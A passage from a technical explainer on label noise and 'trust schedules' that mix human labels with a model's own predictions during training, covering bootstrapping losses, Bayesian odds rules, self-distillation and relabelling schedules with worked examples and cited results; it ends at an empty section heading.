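# Scheduling trust between human labels and a model's own judgment across training

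## Why training must weigh labels against a model's own predictions

Supervised learning, the most common way to train a machine-learning model, uses examples paired with answers, called labels. A label can be the word "cat" on a photograph, the sum in an arithmetic problem, or a rater's verdict that one chatbot reply is better than another. Developers show the model an example, compare its answer with the label, and adjust the model slightly so that its answer is closer to the label next time. Annotators and experts supply many labels, and search engines and other models supply many more. The term "overseer" covers whoever supplies or approves labels.

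Some labels are wrong. When somebody has labeled a cat "dog", a model partway through training often still gives the right answer because it has already processed thousands of other cats. Some training methods make use of this by training the model towards a mixture of the label and its own prediction, rather than the label alone. Many of these methods change the mixture as training goes on. A trust schedule is a rule that sets the mixture.

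### Labels, losses and targets

A classifier's prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. The target is the answer, or mix of answers, that training pushes the prediction towards. The loss is a number that measures how far apart the two are, and training consists of many small changes to the model that lower it. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

loss = − Σ target(k) × log prediction(k), summed over the possible answers k.

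In ordinary training, the target is the label, which puts all its weight on one answer. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer, so it falls as the probability rises, even if the label is wrong.

The alternative is a mixed target:

target = (1 − w) × label + w × prediction.

Here w, the trust weight, is the share that comes from the model. In *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) trained image classifiers this way, using "bootstrapping" losses that are an early and widely copied case of the formula. Their β is the label's share, so it equals 1 − w.

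Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", and a model gives cat 0.80, dog 0.15 and fox 0.05. If the model's prediction has weight w = 0.3, the training target is dog 0.745, cat 0.24 and fox 0.015. Dog is still the most probable answer, but the push towards it is weaker than with the label alone. With w = 0.7, the target is cat 0.56, dog 0.405 and fox 0.035. Cat is now the most probable answer, so the prediction has overridden the label. An override happens when w exceeds 1 / (1 + g), where g is the model's probability for its most probable answer minus its probability for the labelled one. Here g is 0.65, so the threshold is about 0.61. Since g is at most 1, an override is impossible when w is one half or less.

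The word "override" should not suggest rebellion, because developers choose the rule that produces overrides, can list every example it affects, and can set w back to zero. By contrast, nobody chose the behaviour of a deployed system that ignores an instruction or carries on after its operator has told it to stop. An override can even make a model more obedient. If a careless rater preferred a reply that ignored the user's request, giving that label less weight weakens the training signal to ignore requests.

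### How labels go wrong

The noise rate, p, is the fraction of labels that are wrong, and it can be high even on easy tasks. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes such as "truck" and "frog". Three workers labelled each image. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority vote was wrong 9% of the time. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred finer classes, 40% of the labels were wrong.

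The damage from a given p depends on where the errors fall. Random error, where every label has the same chance of changing to any other class, does surprisingly little harm. With ten classes and p = 80%, a fifth of the cats are still labeled "cat", while each of the nine wrong labels appears on only about 9% of them, so the right label remains the most common. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) showed in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that an ideal classifier with c classes keeps its accuracy until p reaches (c − 1)/c, which is 90% for ten classes.

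Training tolerates less label error when the errors depend on the class. Annotators confuse trucks with automobiles far more often than with frogs, so their mistakes concentrate on one wrong label. When all the errors in a class go to a single other class, Oyen and colleagues put the tipping point at a 50% error rate, regardless of the number of classes.

Labeling errors can also depend on the individual example, which may be blurred, cropped, or atypical of its class. The same team generated artificial data in ten clusters and relabeled the points farthest from any boundary, giving each its most plausible wrong class. Accuracy fell markedly at a noise rate of only 10%. This is a worst case, and human mistakes probably lie closer to the boundaries, but they do depend on the example. Wei and colleagues grouped the images of each CIFAR-10 class by appearance and compared the pattern of human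 errors across groups with that of artificial errors that had the same class-to-class rates. The difference was highly statistically significant.

Labellers also make systematic errors, which they all share. Wei and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how common these are. At least one of the three workers was wrong on 40.21% of the images, so all three were right on 59.79%. Yet all three agreed on 60.27%. The difference, 0.48%, is about 240 images on which three people working separately gave the same wrong answer, though in some of these the official label may be wrong instead. If the workers' errors had been independent and spread evenly over the classes, the expected number would be about three. In CIFAR-100 the problem affects whole classes. For pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars, workers chose one particular wrong label more often than the right one.

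Systematic error is the hardest to correct because every ordinary check depends on disagreement, and labellers who share a mistake agree with each other. Collecting more votes only confirms the mistake. The model's own predictions don't reveal it either, because the model learns a consistent mistake like any other pattern in the data. If the same labellers marked the test set, copying their mistake raises the measured accuracy. Exposing the mistake takes a gold label, meaning one that somebody has checked carefully enough, and by a different method, to count as the truth.

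Some wrong labels can't be corrected by replacing them with the model's prediction. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) collected pictures through image search and had people check about 212,000 of them. Many of the mislabeled pictures showed things outside the list of classes, so any class the model could predict for them would also be wrong.

### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

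Most trust schedules rely on the observation that a network usually learns right and wrong labels at different speeds. If it learned both at the same speed, mixed targets would be pointless because its prediction would just repeat the label.

Modern networks are large enough to memorise their training labels, meaning they can reproduce each label without learning a rule that carries over to new examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard image networks without changing any settings. One of them, a small version of the Inception network, reached 100% accuracy on the random labels but only 9.78% on the test images, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and a thousand classes, a larger network still matched 95.2%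 of the random labels.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tracked accuracy on both the training data and separate clean data. The network learned simple patterns first. Its accuracy on the clean data peaked before it had fitted all its training labels, then declined as it fitted the rest.

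The most direct evidence comes from Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020). *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* describes training a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomly changed, and tracking the mislabelled images separately. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of these images, even though it had only received false labels for them. Later it predicted the false labels. To preserve the early predictions, the team added a loss term that kept the network's predictions close to a running average of its past ones. This raised test accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2%, and from 53.8% to 73.9% when 80% of the labels were randomised.

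A network learns the correct labels before the wrong ones because, under cross-entropy, the push on each answer's score is the target minus the prediction. Suppose 100 photographs of cats include 60 with the right label and 40 with various wrong ones, and a fresh network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. The correct labels push the score for "cat" up by 0.9 each, a total of 54, while the wrong ones push it down by 0.1 each, a total of 4, so the network learns "cat". Once it gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the correct labels push the score up by a total of only 6 and the wrong ones push it down by 36. The network already fits the correct examples, so further training mostly pushes it to fit the mistakes. A network with enough parameters can fit them individually, using details peculiar to each photograph.

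Liu and colleagues proved that this happens even in a linear model separating two clouds of points, provided the clouds are tight and the number of dimensions is close to the number of examples. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) extends the proof to a two-layer convolutional network. At the end of the first stage, the network classifies every training example, including the mislabelled ones, by its true class. By the end of the second stage, it has fitted a fixed share of the false labels, and its test error is at least half the smaller of the two classes' noise rates.

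Language models show a similar sequence. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), models trained on addition problems, some with false answers such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143, first learned to add and only later reproduced the false answers. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) reports a comparable effect in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several solutions to a problem and earns a reward for each one whose final answer matches the label. Early in training, the model increasingly gave correct answers even to problems with wrong labels, because what it learned from other problems carried over.

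### Where the order weakens or reverses

The arithmetic in the cat example works only if correct labels outweigh any single kind of wrong one. The 2025 proof, which covers two classes, therefore requires noise rates below one half. Past that point, a network still learns the dominant pattern first, but that pattern is now the error. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) tested an extreme case by giving every MNIST digit a randomly chosen wrong label. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the true digit never appeared as an image's label and the network learned to avoid it.

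Human error narrows the gap well before that. Wei and colleagues trained the same network on human labels and on artificial ones with identical class-to-class error rates. The network memorised the human mistakes more readily, presumably because people err on images that resemble the wrong class. On the noisiest set, with about 40% of the human labels wrong, ordinary training reached 77.7% accuracy, against 92.9% with clean labels. Accuracy with the artificial errors was nine points higher than with the human ones. Much of the evidence for early learning comes from random flips, so it probably overstates how long the useful period lasts on real data. However, the regularisation method of Liu and colleagues did slightly better on CIFAR-10's human errors than on the artificial ones.

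The training procedure also affects how a model responds to wrong labels. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, slowed the memorisation of random labels with little harm to learning on real ones. For language models, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a comparison by Kim and colleagues in which methods that adjust only a small set of parameters were more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20% to 60%.

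In one setting, networks fitted wrong labels slightly sooner than correct ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, with some of the answers replaced at random. They used full-batch training, in which every step uses the entire training set instead of a small random sample. A three-layer network on MNIST showed the same order. Liu and Lu's explanation is that each wrong label can pull harder on the network at the start than each correct one. Large language models do not train on full batches, so the result is more a reason to doubt that networks always fit correct labels first than a refutation of the general pattern. In the addition experiment with 80% of the labels wrong, the networks' raw answers were poor, yet keeping only the dominant frequency in each neuron's weights recovered nearly perfect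 addition. The networks had learned to add, but this did not show in their predictions, and the mixed target uses only those predictions.

### Calibration

A trust schedule that relies on the model's confidence needs the model to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose the model classifies 100 photographs with 80% confidence in each answer. It is calibrated at that level if 80 of the answers are right, and overconfident if only 60 are.

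Even a perfectly calibrated model's confidence must be compared with the label noise rate before it can justify overriding a label. Suppose a calibrated model is 90% confident on each of 1,000 photographs, and the labels are also right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the model's. On average, both are right on 810 photographs, both are wrong on 10, the model alone is right on 90, and the label alone is right on the other 90. So when exactly one of them is right, it is equally likely to be the model or the label, despite the model's 90% confidence.

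A fair test of calibration also needs gold labels on examples that the model has not trained on. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels matched all of them, so its confidence on those images reflected only memorisation.

### The dilemma

If w stays at zero, the model eventually copies its labellers' mistakes. Raising w too soon reinforces the model's own mistakes instead. In the first steps of training its predictions are close to arbitrary, so a target made mostly of them trains the model to keep answering as it already does. The next steps then fit targets that contain its early errors, and its confidence in those errors grows. If the schedule raises w as confidence grows, w rises on exactly the examples where it should fall. Reed and colleagues warned in 2014 that too much scepticism about the labels could produce "a delusional agent".

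Waiting too long causes a failure that is harder to notice. Once the network has memorised a wrong label, its prediction matches that label, so no value of w can correct the error. The useful period lies between too early and too late, and its length depends on the noise, the network and the training procedure. The developer knows none of these exactly in advance, so many schemes raise w gradually or lower it again. The problem is more serious when the labels come from a supervisor less capable than the model being trained, because the model may often be right where the label is wrong, and the supervisor may be unable to check which is correct.

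## How much weight the label and the prediction each deserve

The best trust weight for an example depends on how often the labels are wrong (the noise rate p) and how reliable the model is on that example. Bayes' rule gives the weight from these two quantities. Estimating p is harder than doing this calculation, and getting a prediction that the label has not already influenced is harder still.

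### Estimating the noise rate

The most direct way to estimate the label error rate p is to have experts recheck a random sample of labels by a more careful procedure and count the errors. If 80 of 400 labels are wrong, the estimate of p is 0.20. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), here 0.02, so the true rate probably lies between 0.16 and 0.24. The sample must be random, because checking only the labels that look suspicious gives an estimate that is too high.

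Repeated annotation needs no experts. Suppose two people label the same examples, choosing between two answers, and each is wrong with probability p independently of the other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is d = 2p(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

If they disagree on 32% of the examples, p is 0.2. This estimate assumes that their errors are independent. Suppose 10% of the examples mislead both people, and on the rest each errs independently about 11% of the time. Each person is still wrong on 20% of the examples, but they now disagree on only 18%, and the formula puts p at about 0.10, half the true value. A gold sample avoids this problem if the experts do not make the same mistakes.

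A network can also learn the error rates during training. Reed and colleagues added a layer that records how often each true class receives each label. Ordinary training doesn't force a network to use the layer this way, so they also required the network to reconstruct the input from its class prediction. On handwritten digits with 40% label noise, the layer recovered the pattern of errors. They warn that more complicated inputs may be difficult to reconstruct.

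### The odds rule

Suppose every photograph shows either a cat or a dog, the two are equally common, and labels are wrong at rate p for both. A calibrated model gives "cat" the probability q, and the label is "dog". If the animal is really a cat, a "dog" label appears with probability p. If it is really a dog, a "dog" label appears with probability 1 − p. When the label's errors are independent of the model's, Bayes' rule multiplies the model's odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

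odds that it is a cat = q/(1 − q) × p/(1 − p).

The prediction should override the label when these odds exceed 1, which happens when

q/(1 − q) > (1 − p)/p.

At p = 0.2 the model therefore needs odds better than 4 to 1 against the label, and at p = 0.4 it needs odds better than 1.5 to 1. In terms of probability, the condition is q > 1 − p, which means the model has to be more reliable on this photograph than the labels are in general.

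An override that passes the threshold can still be wrong. If the model is 90% confident, its odds are 9 to 1. With p = 0.2, the combined odds are 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, so the model is right about 69% of the time when it disagrees with the label. Out of 1,000 such photographs, only the model is right on 180 and only the label is right on 80. Overriding is the better policy, but nearly a third of overrides replace a correct label with a wrong one. With p = 0.4, the same model would be right in 86% of disagreements.

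The rule depends on a good estimate of p. Estimates from 0.16 to 0.24 give thresholds between about 5 to 1 and 3 to 1. But a developer who relied on the two annotators with shared mistakes, whose disagreements gave an estimate of p = 0.10, would demand 9 to 1 when 4 to 1 was enough.

When the error rate differs between classes, so does the threshold. Suppose a radiologist misses 30% of pneumonia cases but wrongly reports pneumonia in only 5% of healthy patients. A "healthy" label is about 3.2 times as likely for a healthy patient as for a sick one (0.95/0.30), so the model can override it when its own odds of pneumonia are above 3.2 to 1. To override a "pneumonia" label, its odds of no pneumonia must be above 14 to 1 (0.70/0.05).

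With three or more classes, the threshold also depends on which wrong labels the annotators choose. For the earlier photograph labelled "dog", the model gave cat 0.80, dog 0.15 and fox 0.05, so its odds for cat over dog are 5.3 to 1. If p = 0.2 and the errors divide evenly between the two wrong classes, only 10% of cats get the label "dog". The threshold is then 0.8/0.1, or 8 to 1, and the label is more likely to be right than the prediction. If every mislabelled cat gets the label "dog", the threshold drops to 4 to 1 and the prediction is more likely to be right.

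Bayes' rule also supplies a trust weight. When errors are symmetric, as in the two-class example, the probabilities that result from combining both sources are exactly a mixture of the label and the prediction, with

w = p / (probability of seeing that label, given q and p).

If a model is 90% confident in "cat" and p = 0.2, the label "dog" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so w is 0.77. The label "cat" has a probability of 0.74, so w is 0.27. The prediction deserves almost three times as much weight when it conflicts with the label, even though the model, its confidence and the labellers are the same.

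### Fixed weights

Early methods used a single weight for every example. Reed and colleagues tried two versions. Soft bootstrapping is the ordinary mixed target, which uses the model's full list of probabilities. Hard bootstrapping first converts the prediction into a single answer, with 1 for the most probable class and 0 for the others:

hard loss = − Σ [(1 − w) × label(k) + w × top answer(k)] × log prediction(k).

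In tests on handwritten digits, the soft version worked best with w = 0.05 and the hard version with w = 0.2. Both weights are too low to override a label, so they only weaken its effect.

If the soft version's target stays fixed during a training step, the push on each answer's score (target minus prediction) equals (1 − w) × (label − prediction). This is 5% smaller than the ordinary push on every example, whether the label is right or wrong. (The target actually moves with the prediction, which adds a small push toward confident answers.) The hard version reduces the push only when the label conflicts with the model's top answer. For the photograph labelled "dog", ordinary training pushes the score for "dog" up by 0.85, and hard bootstrapping pushes it up by 0.65.

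This probably explains why the hard version did better in most of the experiments. On the digits, the team replaced labels using a fixed scheme that paired each digit with one wrong digit. Hard bootstrapping helped considerably, while soft bootstrapping was only slightly better than ordinary training. On faces each labelled with one of seven emotions, ordinary training reached 85.3% accuracy, the soft version 85.6% and the hard version 86.8%.

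The largest gain came in detecting people in photographs, where the usual labelling error is a missing label. If annotators outline only one of two people, ordinary training penalises the network for finding the other. Average precision, a combined measure of missed people and false alarms, rose from 30.9% to 43.6% with soft bootstrapping and to 44.6% with hard bootstrapping. An existing method, which ignores the network's four most confident detections when computing the loss, had reached 44.1%. For detection across 200 kinds of object, the gain was only half a percentage point.

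Later results were less favourable to fixed weights. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Bootstrap for Combating Label Noise*, found that the best fixed weight changed with the noise level. On CIFAR-10 with random label errors, fixed bootstrapping did worse than ordinary training at every noise rate tested. At 50% noise, its accuracy was 79.2%, against 81.3% for ordinary training. One difference from the digit experiments is that Reed and colleagues first trained their networks on the labels alone, so the predictions were already fairly good when they were added to the target.

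Zhou and colleagues replaced the fixed weight with two weights for each example, one for the label and one for the prediction. At each step the algorithm finds small changes to these weights that would reduce the loss on 1,000 clean images, then trains with the adjusted weights. This raised accuracy at 50% noise to 88.5%. Much of the improvement came from the clean images rather than the predictions, since an older method that uses the clean images only to reweight the given labels reached 85.3%.

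Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from theory in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*. Knowledge distillation means training a model, the student, partly on the predictions of another, the teacher. In their Bayesian account, the teacher's prediction counts as extra labels for each example. A trust weight of 0.2 makes it worth a quarter of a label, and a weight of 0.5 makes it worth a whole one. They argue that this number should be higher where the teacher is more reliable, such as on a sharp photograph rather than a blurred one. They add that a slightly less accurate teacher with better calibration can be more useful, because the student copies all of the teacher's probabilities. The weight can also vary over time, as in a trust schedule.

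### Training against the labels

In all these methods w lies between 0 and 1. Das and Sanghavi (2023) showed in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* that the best value can be greater than 1. In self-distillation, developers train a model on the labels, then train a second model of the same design on a mixture of the labels and the first model's predictions. The second model has no extra capacity and no new data, so any improvement must come from how it uses the labels.

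Their main analysis covers linear regression, where a label is a number equal to the true value plus random noise. Training includes a penalty on large coefficients, which makes the model fit the data less closely. The second model's expected error has two parts. Variance is the part due to the particular noise in the labels, and bias is the part that would remain if one averaged over many noisy sets of labels. As w rises from 0 to 1, variance falls, because the first model has already smoothed out some of the noise. Bias rises, because the second model applies the penalty to predictions that the first model has already shrunk. The weight that minimises the total is

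w* = Σ (γ²/λ − θⱼ) cⱼ²/(1 + cⱼ)³ ÷ Σ (γ²cⱼ/λ + θⱼ) cⱼ²/(1 + cⱼ)⁴.

Each sum runs over the independent directions j in which the data vary. γ² is the variance of the label noise, λ is the strength of the penalty, and θⱼ is the square of the true coefficient in direction j. cⱼ is λ divided by the squared spread of the data in direction j, so it is large where the data vary little and the penalty dominates.

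With one direction and c = θ = 1, the formula reduces to w* = 2(s − 1)/(s + 1), where s = γ²/λ. If s = 1, the best weight is 0 and the predictions don't help. The best weight is 1 at s = 3 and 1.6 at s = 9, and it approaches 2 as the noise grows.

A weight of 1.6 means that the target is 1.6 times the prediction minus 0.6 times the label, so training pushes the model away from the label. This can help because the first model's prediction still contains some of the label's noise (half of it in this example). Subtracting 0.6 of the label leaves 1.6 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.2 of the noise in the target, compared with 0.5 if the target were the prediction alone. The subtraction removes the same proportion of the true signal, so it helps only when the noise is large.

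In this one-direction example, a stronger penalty would have the same effect. Das and Sanghavi proved that, for any number of directions, the best w is 0 when the penalty is already at its best value for ordinary training. Self-distillation can still give a lower error than any penalty alone if the penalty and w are changed together. This happens, for example, when the true coefficients are largest in the directions where the data vary most. Das and Sanghavi also constructed cases in which self-distillation doesn't lower the error.

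For classification, they analysed a second model trained only on the first one's predictions, so that w = 1. Under strong assumptions about the data, there is a range of noise rates in which the first model gets every mislabelled training example wrong and the second gets them all right. In one of their settings, the guaranteed range runs from 37.5% to 46.1%. The first model gives these examples' true class a probability below one half, but well above the zero in the label. Trained on this better target, the second model gives the true class a probability above one half. At lower noise rates the first model already makes no mistakes, and at higher ones both fail.

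The experiments used image networks pretrained on other data and trained only the final layer. On Caltech-256, a set of pictures in 257 classes, with half the labels wrong at random, a second model was 8.5 points more accurate than the first at w = 1 and 10.0 points more accurate at w = 1.5. With a different network, the gain was 2.0 points at w = 1 and 5.9 at w = 3.5. Raising w above 1 helped less when the errors were confined to easily confused classes. On Food-101, a set of pictures of dishes, the gain with one network was practically the same at w = 1 (1.85 points) and w = 1.2 (1.87 points). These comparisons kept the penalty at one standard value, so part of the advantage of w > 1 may come from a penalty that was too weak for such noisy labels.

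Using predictions helped more as label noise increased. On Caltech-256 with random errors, a second model with w = 1 gained nothing when the labels were clean, 2.5 points at 10% noise and 6.1 points at 30%. With clean labels on CIFAR-100 and Food-101, the second model did slightly worse than the first.

### The best combination for two classes

Das and Sanghavi looked for the best single weight. Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, asked a broader question: of all possible ways to turn a prediction and a noisy label into a new target, which gives the most accurate model in the next round? Their main setting has two classes, whose examples form two clouds of points around opposite centres, and labels that are wrong with a known probability p below one half. The model is linear and gives each example a score, positive for one class and negative for the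 other. The best target is

target = 2 / [1 + (p/(1 − p))^label × exp(−a × score) × (π₋/π₊)] − 1.

The label is +1 or −1, and the target lies between the two. Three factors multiply together in the square brackets to give the odds that the true class is −1:

- **The label.** The factor p/(1 − p) has the label as its exponent. With p = 0.2, a label of +1 multiplies the odds of the negative class by 1/4 and a label of −1 multiplies them by 4.
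- **The prediction.** The number a converts the score into odds. It depends on how far apart the clouds are, how many features there are for each training example, and how accurate the current model is. A score near zero leaves the odds almost unchanged, and a large positive score makes the negative class very unlikely.
- **The class frequencies.** π₋ and π₊ are the shares of the two classes in the data. If the classes are equally common, this factor is 1.

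The rest of the formula converts the odds into a probability and then rescales it to run from −1 to +1. A target of 0.4, for example, means a 70% probability that the true class is +1.

When the classes are equally common, this is the odds rule. If the label is −1, the target is positive only when exp(a × score), the model's odds for the positive class, exceeds (1 − p)/p. For a model that is 90% confident in the positive class and p = 0.2, the formula gives 2/(1 + 4/9) − 1 = 0.38, which is equivalent to the same 69% probability as before. Javanmard and colleagues thus proved that, in this setting, the Bayesian probability is the best possible target for the next round. This needed proof because a target that describes the current example accurately might not also train the best model.

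In the same analysis, another round of retraining improves a poor model but can make a good one worse, even with the best target.

In theory, the formula beats two simpler methods in every round. Full retraining discards the labels and uses the model's top answers as the new targets, so w = 1 everywhere. Consensus-based retraining keeps only the examples on which the label and the top answer agree. Of these two, consensus-based retraining is better when the model is still poor, and full retraining is better once the model is good enough to do without the labels.

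*The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata, 2025) studies retraining on predictions alone in a similar two-cloud setting. With clean labels, the first model can add only soft probabilities, and a second round reduced the error by less than 0.4 percentage points. With noisy labels, hard answers usually did about as well as soft probabilities. Most of the benefit therefore comes from replacing wrong labels rather than from the finer information in the probabilities. Accuracy fell after too many rounds.

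In tests on real images, Javanmard and colleagues again trained only the final layer of an existing network. The scores do not follow the theory exactly, so they fitted two bell curves to the scores and calculated the odds from those curves. They flipped labels at random and gave the method the true value of p. The table shows test accuracy for telling pho from ramen after ten rounds of retraining, averaged over three runs.

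| Noise rate | First model | Full retraining | Consensus | Bayes formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 58.1% | 62.6% | 64.9% | 76.6% |
| 0.40 | 67.5% | 74.6% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| 0.35 | 73.2% | 79.3% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| 0.30 | 79.5% | 83.1% | 87.3% | 85.4% |

The formula clearly outperformed consensus at the highest noise rate, but not immediately. After one round at p = 0.45, consensus led 63.6% to 60.5%. On chest X-rays with the same noise rate, the formula reached 71.4% after ten rounds and consensus reached 70.0%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. At noise rates of 0.30 and 0.35, consensus was slightly better on the soup images.

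Consensus is hard to beat when the noise is moderate. Suppose the first model is as accurate on its training images as on the test images, and its errors are independent of the label errors. At p = 0.30, the label and the top answer then agree on 62% of the images, and the shared answer is right on 90% of those. Filtering has cut the noise rate from 30% to 10% without any estimate of p or any calibration. At p = 0.45, the two agree on only 51% of the images and are right on 63% of those, so the filtered data are still very noisy and careful weighting of weak evidence makes more of a difference.

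These tests favour the formula by giving it the true value of p, which a developer with real data would have to estimate. They also cover only random errors between two classes, which are easier to handle than human mistakes.

### When the model has already seen the label

The odds rule multiplies the evidence from the label by the evidence from the model, which is valid only if their errors are independent. They are not independent once the model has trained on that label. Training moves the model's prediction towards the label well before the model memorises it, so the rule in effect counts the label twice.

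We can calculate the size of this effect in the linear model of Javanmard and colleagues. After the first round, each training example's score is a weighted sum of all the labels, with more weight on the labels of similar examples. Every example is most similar to itself, so its own label gets a large weight, approximately the number of features divided by the number of examples. With 800 features and 1,000 examples, as in their simulations, an example's own label contributes 0.8 in the direction of that label. Suppose the centre of each cloud is 1.5 standard deviations from the midpoint between them, and p = 0.3. The other labels then contribute an average of 0.9 in the direction of the true class. If the example's own label is right, the score averages 1.7 on the correct side. If the label is wrong, which is when the model's judgment is needed, the score averages only 0.1 on the correct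 side, and the model does little better than chance, getting about 54% of such examples right.

Their method therefore includes a memory correction, which subtracts each example's own contribution from its score. In this illustration, the correction raises the average score on a mislabelled example from 0.1 to 0.9, and the model gets about 80% of these examples right, the same as on new data. In later rounds, the correction also subtracts the effect of the previous target and removes part of the previous model from the new one. As the dataset grows very large, the result approaches what fresh data in every round would give. The analysis by Takanami and colleagues contains a similar term for the influence of earlier models' labels.

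A deep network depends on its training labels in much more complicated ways, so no such simple subtraction exists for it. Fang and colleagues call the resulting problem "cyclic dependence", meaning that a model learns from targets it helped to produce from the same data.

The practical remedy is to use held-out predictions. Developers divide the training set into, say, five parts, train a model on four of them, and use it to predict the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every example a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on its label. This requires five training runs, and each model trains on a fifth less data than the final one. Near-duplicates, such as neighbouring frames of a video, have to go in the same part. Otherwise a model can learn a wrong label from one copy and repeat it on the other.

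Held-out predictions still need calibration against the truth, because a model trained on noisy labels learns to predict the labels. If a photograph shows a cat with probability q, then under symmetric errors the label is "cat" with probability (1 − p)q + p(1 − q), which is at most 1 − p. The odds rule allows an override only when the model's confidence is above 1 − p, so a model that had learned the label probabilities perfectly would never override a label if developers used its raw confidence. They can recover q by subtracting p from the raw confidence and dividing by 1 − 2p. With p = 0.2, a raw confidence of 0.74 becomes 0.9. The division also magnifies any error in the raw confidence, fivefold when p = 0.4, so calibrating on gold labels is safer when the noise is high.

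Nor do held-out predictions remove systematic errors, since the other four parts contain them too.

Independence can also fail because some examples are harder than others. Suppose half the photographs are easy and have 4% wrong labels, while the other half are hard and have 36%. The overall noise rate is 20%, which gives a threshold of 4 to 1. The correct threshold is 24 to 1 for the easy photographs and 1.8 to 1 for the hard ones. If a model is 90% confident that the label on an easy photograph is wrong, it is right only 27% of the time, rather than the 69% calculated from the overall rate. Developers can reduce this error by estimating p separately for different kinds of example. They can also have experts check a random sample of the disagreements at each level of confidence, which measures how often the model is right without assuming independence.

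## When to shift the weight during training

The best trust weight w depends on how reliable the model is, which changes as it trains. A schedule is meant to raise w after the model's predictions have become more accurate than its labels but before it has memorised those labels.

### The shape of the curve

A constant w that is high enough to allow overrides fills the first targets with arbitrary predictions, so many schedules start near zero and rise. If u is the fraction of training completed, the simplest is a linear ramp, w = u. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, stays low for longer and then climbs faster:

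w = 1 / (1 + e^(−B(u − 0.5))),

where B sets the steepness. *VISTA* (2026) describes a method that trains a network partly on the averaged predictions of its own earlier versions. Its curve rises fastest at the start:

w = (1 − e^(−2u)) / (1 − e^(−2)).

The table gives w at five points in training. The last row is a schedule that switches from labels to predictions in one step.

| Schedule | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
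|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Half a cosine wave | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Sigmoid, B = 8 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Sigmoid, B = 16 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| VISTA | 0 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Single switch at 35% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the VISTA curve, w passes one half and overrides become possible after 28% of training, compared with 50% on the linear, cosine and sigmoid curves. *VISTA* justifies the fast start on the grounds that training error typically falls steeply at first and then slowly. This argument is weaker when labels are wrong, because memorising wrong labels also lowers the training error.

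### Relabelling everything at once

In *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues (2018) used the single switch. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with the given labels for 70 epochs (passes through the training data). After each later epoch, they replaced every label with the network's average prediction over the previous ten epochs, so w jumped from 0 to 1. After 200 epochs, they trained a new network from scratch on the final labels.

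Setting w to 1 causes two problems. First, the network could reach zero loss by giving every picture the same class, since the labels would change to match. The team therefore penalised average predictions that departed from the known class frequencies. Second, a target equal to the prediction produces no gradient, so training stalls. The team countered this with another loss term that rewarded the network for concentrating each prediction on one class.

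The switch must also come before the network memorises the labels. Whether the network memorised them depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the model. At a low rate (0.02), accuracy on test images rose early and then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. At a high rate (0.2), accuracy stayed high for all 120 epochs of the experiment. Tanaka and colleagues used fairly high rates until they had finished relabelling.

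Because of this, the method still worked well when relabelling started late. When the team replaced 70% of the labels with random ones, relabelling from the first epoch gave 38.0% accuracy on held-out images. Starting at epoch 50 gave 84.7%, and starting at epoch 70, 100 or 150 gave between 85.5% and 86.1%. When the team instead changed 40% of the labels in certain classes to a similar class, starting at the first epoch gave 58.4%, and all the later starts gave at least 90.3%.

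The right starting time also depends on what the network has already learned. On Clothing1M, a set of a million photographs from shopping sites with about 38% of the labels wrong, the team began relabelling in the first epoch because the network had already trained on ImageNet. Final accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 66.8% for ordinary training.

Abrupt replacement worked best with soft labels, which keep the network's full list of probabilities. When the team used only the network's top answer, replacing the 500 most doubtful labels per epoch worked better than replacing all 45,000 at once.

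### Early stopping as a schedule

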